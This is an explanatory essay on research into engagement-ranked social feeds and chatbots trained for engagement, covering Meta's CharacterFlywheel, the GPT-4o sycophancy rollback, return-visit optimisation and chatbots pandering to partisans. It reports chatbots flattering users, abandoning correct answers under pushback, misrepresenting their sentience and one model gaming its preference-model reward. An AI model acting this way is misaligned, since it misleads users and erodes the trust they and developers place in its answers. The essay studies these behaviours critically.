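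On Facebook, the chronological feed also changed what people saw. It cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from sources on the other political side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, because more posts came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

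Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters). Iyer describes two related experiments with the same result for polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. The newest paper to use the 2020 data, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports that reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

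Iyer collects the researchers' explanations. Three months may have been too short. People with a chronological feed still read posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Changing anyone's mind during a presidential campaign is hard, and politics is a small part of Facebook, where posts that linked to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw. If persuasion is difficult, the ranking probably never had much effect on people's opinions. But it could have had a large effect that the experiment missed if three months was too short or if the ranking reaches people through their friends.

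### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta changed the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues were using as their comparison. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so more than half of it came after election day.

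Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to measure how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of those views was about 24% lower than before. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and many readers took this as a sign that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may have caused a considerable part of that gap.

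If the measures cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them that share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's. The ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden a larger effect of the measures.

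The dispute also matters for the finding about attitudes, though less. If Meta had made its ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment could more easily have missed a small difference in attitudes between users of that feed and users of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they can't say whether the experiment missed such a difference. The other 2020 experiments lend the finding some support, because even a 70% cut in exposure to untrustworthy sources did not change attitudes, but they took place in the same unusual months.

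Researchers have since argued about how far Meta's involvement compromised the project. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly reject a description of the research as "granting industry partners control over the coding of variables". Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that results are hard to replicate when they rely on a platform's own classifiers, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to monitor its independence, as saying that Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but that the studies were rigorous and carefully checked.

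Careful checking could not have solved the break-glass problem. Although the researchers had registered their plans in advance, Meta did not have to register its changes. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

### X, with the ranking switched on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

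That starting point made two experiments possible. The researchers could test the effect of switching the ranked feed off for people who already had it, as in the Meta study, and of switching it on for people with the chronological feed, which the Meta study had not tried.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
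| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on moved opinions to the right. People also gave more priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th. Switching the ranking off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off group was about three times as large, so sample size doesn't explain the difference.

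Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current court case or a foreign leader are less settled. They would have reported no political effect from X's ranking if they had asked only about parties, which are the sole focus of much of the debate over polarisation.

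#### How the effect outlasts the ranking

Their proposed explanation for the asymmetry involves the accounts people follow. Some participants let a browser extension save the first 100 posts of each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The ranked feed also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was only a percentage point higher.

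Switching the ranking on made participants more likely to follow conservative activists, some of whom they had seen in the ranked feed, but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Before the experiment there had been no such difference.

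People who switch to the chronological feed after years of using the ranked one stop seeing posts from strangers, but they still follow the accounts they found through the ranking. Their feed therefore changes less than might be expected, and their opinions may not change at all. The figures in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along.

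That resemblance is only suggestive, because the two groups already differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older, better educated and heavier users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the groups on such traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For example, people who seek out the chronological setting may like to be in control, and may react differently when someone takes it away.

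The result for switching the algorithm on also comes from only 1,206 people, and the researchers had data on followed accounts for fewer than half of them. The shift on the overall index could plausibly be as small as 0.04 standard deviations or as large as 0.21. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, and Democrats hardly moved.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the ranking favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. The conservative tilt in the experiment therefore may not be due to Elon Musk, who bought the company the autumn before the experiment and endorsed Trump a year after it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist who commented on the experiment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranking promotes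 whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts in this period happened to be conservative. In another country or year, they might come from the left.

Switching the ranking off didn't change attitudes in either the Meta or the X experiment, but switching it on did change them on X. Facebook's ranking may therefore have affected people's attitudes even though switching it off didn't. The X result might not apply to Facebook, because X had a larger share of political content and far more posts from strangers, and nobody has run the switch-on experiment on Facebook.

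### Whether a chronological feed is a remedy

Experiments give limited support to the chronological feed as a remedy for the problems of ranking, though critics of ranking often propose it and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. On X, it showed them more posts from news organisations. It has not reduced dislike of the other party on any of the three platforms.

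Changing the ranking has worked better than removing it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed for 1,256 users and changed only their exposure to hostile political posts. A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party and support for partisan violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The software pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones for others.

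After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both shifts are small, and their confidence intervals nearly include zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two changes to the feed had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues argue that swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one changes too much at once to produce a clear result. The swap removes some hostile posts along with many harmless ones, and it lets in other hostile posts.

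A larger and longer test found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity and demoted insults. Another added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, about as much as the gap grows in two and a half years in the United States on average. The browser extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

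Most other outcomes, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news, did not change. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly those whose ranking added news. That ranking was one of the two that reduced polarisation most clearly. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X, so the commercial cost looked small. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't assume their current ranking is the best compromise between profit and the public good.

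All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everybody else's stay the same, so they can't show what would happen if a platform changed every feed at once. Politicians and journalists might then write different posts, because different posts would succeed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone on a network had a chronological feed. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rises in about a third of the simulated runs. The debate as a whole becomes less segregated, an effect that, according to the paper, a test on individuals would miss. A model is weaker evidence than an experiment because its results depend on its assumptions. But only platforms could run an experiment on a whole network, and they would have to give up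 some engagement to do it.

When someone switches to a chronological feed may matter as much as the choice of feed. If X's ranking affects people mainly by introducing them to accounts they then follow, a chronological option would protect new users best, before they have built up a list of accounts. Someone who switches later would also need to unfollow some of those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who were already active on X, and 76% of them were on the ranked feed when the experiment began. Nobody has yet assigned newcomers to one feed or the other and tracked them from their first day.

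## Whether chatbots are trained and run for engagement

Chatbots would share the harms that critics attribute to engagement-based ranking only if their developers also select for engagement. Developers could do this during training, by rewarding answers that make people likely to keep chatting. They could also do it later, by giving different versions of the chatbot to different groups of users and keeping the one that brings people back (A/B testing). There is strong evidence of both practices for chatbots built as entertainment. There is less evidence for general assistants such as ChatGPT, and their best-documented failure came partly from asking users what they liked.

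### How Meta trains its characters

Meta has published an unusually full account of training a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states openly that the goal is engagement. Meta made 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its general-purpose model Llama 3.1, and launched the product publicly in July 2024.

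Training needs a score for each reply, but engagement is a total of what many people do over a week, so it can't be used directly. Meta therefore trains other models as proxies for engagement, and repeats the same cycle for each version.

The cycle starts with users' conversations with the current version. Software removes private and unsafe material, drops near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. Annotators then read a conversation and rank two possible replies by how engaging they are. They also mark replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase. Meta discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, because a model could otherwise learn to rank replies by little else.

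Meta uses the rankings to train a preference model, with the same formula as the reward model in ordinary chatbot training. It also trains smaller models on what users did. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another predicts whether the user will give a thumbs up. These predictions closely resemble those in X's ranking formula.

Next, Meta generates several replies to each sampled message, scores them and keeps the best one if it scores high enough. The predictions of whether the user will continue the chat or give a thumbs up help rank the replies. The new version learns to imitate the chosen replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage the score comes mainly from the preference model.

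Finally, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the old one, and reports breadth and depth. "Breadth" is how often people use the product during the test, averaged over everyone in the group. "Depth" is total engagement divided by the number of people who engaged. Suppose people with the old version chat on two days out of seven, and those who chat send 100 messages each. An 8.8% rise in breadth would bring the days to about 2.2, and a 19.4% rise in depth would bring the messages to about 119.

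Those percentages are the largest gains Meta reports. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and cut depth by 2.9%. Meta had trained that version too hard for high scores from its preference model. On users' conversations, the model scored version 12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but on internal conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had also started to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to write replies that score well instead of replies that users like.

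They also explain why they did not use the two behaviour predictions in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs learns to favour flattery. Users also tend to give the thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a chatbot trained directly on those ratings would learn to ask fewer questions, even useful ones.

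*CharacterFlywheel* shows that engagement training works, at least for this product. It doesn't show that anyone trains an information assistant this way, and Nie and colleagues contrast their characters with assistants that people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. The main reward came from annotators, whose judgments Meta could check more closely than users' behaviour. But Meta had asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, so the reward was still a forecast of engagement, made by people instead of software. As engagement rose, the characters also got better at following instructions, by one measure. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions.

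### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the finished model, much as X's weights shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (It adds that memory made the problem worse in some cases.)

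OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but doesn't report what they showed for this update. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people who had the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. By then, daily and weekly return had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI went back to a version from March,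 but this didn't entirely solve the problem, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People involved called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

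This is better evidence for the continuity view than Meta's characters, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for ordinary questions. The general assistant became more flattering, and users' response to the new version helped get it released. But the case differs from feeds in its details. The training signal that OpenAI blames came from ratings that people gave deliberately, whereas a feed can learn from a pause that meant nothing. Return visits seem to have mattered later, when OpenAI was choosing which version to launch. The company withdrew the update within days, after its most vocal users complained.

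### Choosing the version people return to

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denies that the company tries to hold people's attention. It states that OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. Return visits may well show that, but they may also show that the product is pleasant, and counting them doesn't distinguish usefulness from pleasantness.

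Another company has published the results of selecting directly for return visits. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, changed the system instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, but not its underlying model. In each round, AI agents searched recent conversations for patterns associated with users coming back, then wrote up to three new sets of instructions. After clinicians reviewed these, Slingshot tested them on real users for about 48 hours. It kept the set that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, or the current instructions if no new set beat them.

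After eight rounds, next-day return had risen by an estimated 13.2%. This is lower than the 29.4% obtained by multiplying the winners' measured gains, because Zhu and colleagues corrected for luck, which usually helps the winner of a noisy comparison. Only two of the eight rounds gave clear evidence of a gain on their own, and the overall improvement became clear only when the researchers combined the rounds.

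Keeping the winner of each round is nearly the process that Brady and Finkel warned would produce a flattering chatbot. Slingshot added a precaution missing from their scenario by rejecting any candidate that did worse than the current instructions on tests of safety or sycophancy, however many users it brought back. Zhu and colleagues don't report that Ash became more flattering. But such tests only catch the faults they measure, so selection can still favour other habits that bring people back.

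Zhu and colleagues defend using return visits as a stand-in for health because Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. This could be because Ash helps, or because people who are getting better find it easier to keep using an app. The researchers chose return visits partly because software logs them automatically, while questionnaires are a burden and many people stop filling them in. Any chatbot maker would be tempted to use return visits for the same reason.

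The shopping assistant in *SkillChain* (2026) is closer to an information assistant than Ash is. Its makers tested it on how long people stayed on the response page, whether they scrolled to the end and whether they came back, and counted an increase in each as an improvement. An answer that led a shopper to the right product in ten seconds would do worse on the first measure than one that took a minute to read.

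### Why asking users may not help

Critics of feeds often suggest that platforms should ask people what they value instead of watching what they click. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed and got mixed results. A thumbs up on a chatbot's answer is also a stated preference, so if people sincerely approve of answers that flatter them, asking for ratings could make a chatbot worse.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do approve. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts chosen because the forum had judged the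 poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, people whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot didn't, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make changes. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many participants in the experiments called the sycophantic chatbot fair or objective.

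The 13% comes from people's answers, on a seven-point scale, about what they would do, and the researchers did not track whether anyone came back. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and did not test a neutral one, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. The subject was personal conflict, where people have more reason to want support than when they ask about heat pumps.

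In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) covered more ordinary tasks and included a chatbot with its normal behaviour. They ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four sets of instructions. The table shows three of them, and the fourth asked for a milder kind of agreeableness.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view | Still correct after the user pushed back |
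|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None (normal behaviour) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and it did not help them write noticeably better emails. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the normal one, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a company gains little approval by making a chatbot more flattering than it already is. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small gain. Meta's A/B tests can detect a difference of 1.5%, and gains of that size will add up to a large one if a company keeps them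 all.

#### Instant ratings and considered judgement

People could change their minds about any of these ratings. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when asked what they expected from AI. One might therefore hope that people would turn against flattery given time to reflect.

Time alone doesn't seem to be enough to put people off a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic version kept rating the conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral version did. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment,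 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which one they would like to go on talking to, a more considered choice than a thumbs up, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

People do seem to change their minds when they learn that the praise is indiscriminate. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't tell from one conversation whether the chatbot would say the same about any plan. HH did well with test users, who saw only their own answers. After the release, people began testing it deliberately. One asked about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who had noticed the same habit and said they could no longer trust its evaluation. Other users in that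 study, particularly people with depression or trauma, were grateful for the support, so knowing about the flattery doesn't put everyone off.

A better version of the remedy would give people the missing information before asking for their opinion. A company could ask for a rating a month later, when the user knows whether the advice worked. It could also show the user how the chatbot responds to the other side of a quarrel. Naveed and Fain's tests include descriptions of the same quarrel from each person's point of view, to check whether the chatbot tells both people they are right. A user who saw both replies could judge either one much better. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, instead of just measuring whether people liked an answer in the moment. That is the right aim, but long-term usefulness is hard to measure for the same reason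 that Slingshot counted return visits instead of sending out questionnaires.

### What might hold flattery back

OpenAI argues that its business gives it the right incentive, because people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe. This is partly convincing. A subscriber pays the same for five questions a month as for five hundred, and every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for, so long conversations bring in no extra money. But subscribers can cancel, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes cancellations as a continuing problem for the company. Subscriptions therefore weaken OpenAI's incentive to lengthen each visit, but it still has an incentive to keep people coming back.

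OpenAI was under that pressure before it carried any ads. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users and which outside experts judged safer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

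Training on tasks that have a right answer is a stronger restraint. In mathematics or programming, software can check the model's result, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however charming. As AI companies compete to do people's work for them, more of the training should reward finishing the job. The weak science and reasoning results from GPT-4o's user ratings also suggest that a company that wants a more capable model has to train it on something other than those ratings. But no software can check whether someone should leave their job or which of two political parties has the better housing policy, so developers still depend on somebody's opinion of the answer. A capable model can also still give in to users. With no special instructions, Naveed and Fain's model often gave up correct answers when the user objected.

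Developers have also taken steps against sycophancy, and some probably reduced engagement. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before a launch. Interviewees in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) complained about chatbots that end every reply with more questions, and one compared this to social media's tricks. OpenAI's default model from May 2026 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

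The clearest case is GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back after users protested its removal in 2025, then retired it in February 2026 despite another protest. Fortune (2026) puts its remaining daily users at 0.1% of the total, or perhaps 100,000 people. A company that cared only about return visits would have had little reason to upset such devoted customers. But OpenAI had little to lose by upsetting so few people, and the model had become a legal and public embarrassment. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up engagement, but it doesn't show how much the company would give up.

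### Advertising

Ads give a company a reason to encourage more conversations, because each one is another chance to show an ad. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI began by testing them on American users of its free and cheaper plans. OpenAI promised always to offer a plan without ads but didn't rule out extending them to other paid plans. It had revenue of $20 billion in 2025 and, according to the same article, expects capital spending of $115 billion by 2029, so it has good reason to seek more revenue.

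OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence answers rules out paid mentions, and the DSA's public repository of advertisements could help outsiders check what advertisers paid to show. But neither removes the incentive to keep people talking to the chatbot.

Longer conversations aren't always better ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people who had exchanged very large numbers of messages with chatbots. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they otherwise did, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This doesn't prove that such messages prolong a conversation, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it more. But a system that learned to predict long conversations from these records would learn to favour those messages,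 whatever the cause.

All this is a reason to expect trouble from advertising, but these sources contain no evidence so far that ads have changed how ChatGPT answers. Comparing the plans with ads to those without could show whether they have, provided that OpenAI trains or instructs the model separately for each. If ads lead ChatGPT to prolong conversations, it should do so more on the plans that have them. If every plan uses the same model and instructions, the effect would also reach people on the ad-free plans, and the comparison would miss it.

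### Agents that speak first

The different-medium view relies on chatbots waiting for a question, which is becoming less true. In late 2025 OpenAI was working on Pulse, a daily news digest that does much the same job as a feed because it selects stories for a particular reader. Platformer reported in December that Altman had delayed Pulse to concentrate on ChatGPT itself.

Personal agents go further. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user has connected, according to Fortune. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to people on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported.

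An agent that can start a conversation has to choose when to interrupt and what to interrupt about, and the company running it has to decide which interruptions are good. If the company counts the messages that users open or answer, this is engagement-based ranking applied to single messages instead of a list of posts. A system judged by the errands it completes without a complaint would be quite different. An agent that books a dentist's appointment while its user is asleep takes up less of their attention than a chatbot that helps them book it. OpenAI made this point about an earlier agent, which could get things done without the user being in the app. Agents therefore weaken the claim that chatbots speak only when asked, but they could still be much less absorbing than feeds.

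People may also have limited patience for chatbots that contact them first. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that staff there really dislike being asked for help by a colleague's ChatGPT, even with work they would happily do if the colleague asked. That is one remark about an unusual workplace, and people may feel differently about their own agent. More worryingly, Meta let the model behind its characters decide when to add a picture to the conversation, and Meta credits those unrequested pictures with a large part of a 2.1% rise in breadth.

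### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can measure how sycophantic a chatbot is, but they can't tell from its answers why it became so, and only the developer knows what it rewarded in training. X has published the weights in its ranking formula, and Meta has explained which user signals it used for its characters and at which stage. The makers of general assistants could likewise list their reward signals and the weight on each. The list would need to include any model that predicts ratings, further messages or return visits, and state whether that model is used in reinforcement learning or only to pick training examples.

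Launch records would be even more informative. For each update, a company could publish the change in return visits alongside the changes in accuracy and sycophancy, and include the versions it tested and rejected. In the case of HH, users' approval is known to have outweighed testers' doubts. If OpenAI's records since then showed that it had rejected several versions as too flattering even though they brought more people back, the continuity view's central claim would look much weaker for ChatGPT. If the records showed no such rejections, the company's promises would be hard to believe.

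A company should report the results separately for plans with and without advertising, and state whether the same model serves both. For agents, it would also need to disclose what it counts as a successful unprompted message and how often users dismiss one. It could also ask a random sample of users to rate an answer on the day they receive it and again a month later, and publish how often their ratings changed. This would measure the difference between what people like at first and what they later think was useful.

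## Whether chatbots create filter bubbles

A filter bubble forms when a system learns something about a person and narrows what it shows them accordingly. A chatbot that flatters all its users alike is not creating filter bubbles by doing so. The term comes from the American activist Eli Pariser. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described two friends who both searched Google for "BP" in 2010, during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw news of the spill and the other saw information for investors. Pariser thought filter bubbles were worse than partisan newspapers because people are alone in their bubbles, can't see them and never chose to enter them.

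### What audits of search engines found

Comparing two friends' search results provides little evidence, and computer scientists soon made the comparison on a larger scale. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2013) had 200 people send the same queries to Google and found that personalisation changed about 12% of the results. The only causes it could measure were whether people were logged in and where they were. Differences by location are often harmless, as when a search for a bakery gives different results in Leeds and Lisbon. *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) gave Google News accounts the habits of different kinds of reader and found that the news they received differed only slightly.

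In their Nature paper *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) studied American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved the results Google showed them, the links they clicked and the sites they visited by other routes. The news sources people clicked on and visited matched their own politics more closely than those in the results did, and were more often unreliable. If Google had been creating filter bubbles, much of that partisanship should already have been in the results.

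This is good evidence against Pariser's account of Google, though it doesn't show that search engines have no influence. A ranking that favours the same outlets for everyone could shape opinion without putting anyone in a filter bubble. People also choose their own search terms, so two partisans may see different results even if Google has no data on either of them.

### The question and the profile

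Suppose Ana, who is on the left, asks a chatbot how to stop landlords from overcharging, while Ben, who is on the right, asks why rent control backfires. Someone scores the slant of each answer from −5 (left) to +5 (right). Ana's answer scores −3 and Ben's scores +3, a gap of 6 points. To find out how much of this is the system's doing, a researcher can ask Ana's question again with Ben's profile. If A(q, p) is the slant of the answer to question q for a user with profile p, then:

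A(Ben's q, Ben's p) − A(Ana's q, Ana's p) = [A(Ana's q, Ben's p) − A(Ana's q, Ana's p)] + [A(Ben's q, Ben's p) − A(Ana's q, Ben's p)]

If Ana's question scores −2 with Ben's profile, the profile accounts for 1 point of the sum of 6 and the questions for the other 5. Only the profile's 1 point is a filter bubble in Pariser's sense. The other 5 come from what Ana and Ben chose to ask, much as Robertson's volunteers chose what to click.

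The search audits found that user profiles changed political results very little. Profiles may have a bigger effect on chatbots, because chatbots write the text that users read. A search engine can reorder pages, but two people who open the same page read the same words. In a chatbot's answer, information about the user can change which point comes first, how confident a claim sounds and whether an objection appears. Search audits usually count the links that two people's results share. That method would miss most of these differences, because two answers can cite the same pages and favor opposite sides.

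Chatbots also get more information about their users, since people write to them in whole sentences and explain their circumstances. Pariser's three complaints apply quite well to a private conversation. Nobody else sees the answer, and the user doesn't see what another person would have got. Users have some choice, because they can usually switch memory off, but a chatbot can still infer their politics from the conversation itself.

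### Simulated partisans

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a language model play five kinds of American, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. These characters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. They argued for their views but never stated their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Both chatbots also recommended different news sources to each side, suited to the character's views, though Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did.

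The 60–90% figure needs careful reading because each character was instructed to persuade the chatbot and to end the conversation with a code word once it judged that it had succeeded. Few real users set out to change a chatbot's opinion. Some of the characters' opinions were also easy to agree with. The right-wing populist, for example, believed that drug companies are financially compromised and that people have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot can accept both and still maintain that vaccines are safe.

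At the end of each session, Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether vaccines do more harm than good, and it said no practically every time, whichever character it had been talking to. Its answers about the cause of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics either. But when asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, it explicitly said no to the right-wing populist only 60–70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. The other replies to conservatives typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. These replies still give the correct information, but a reader who wants to believe the rumour can come away believing it.

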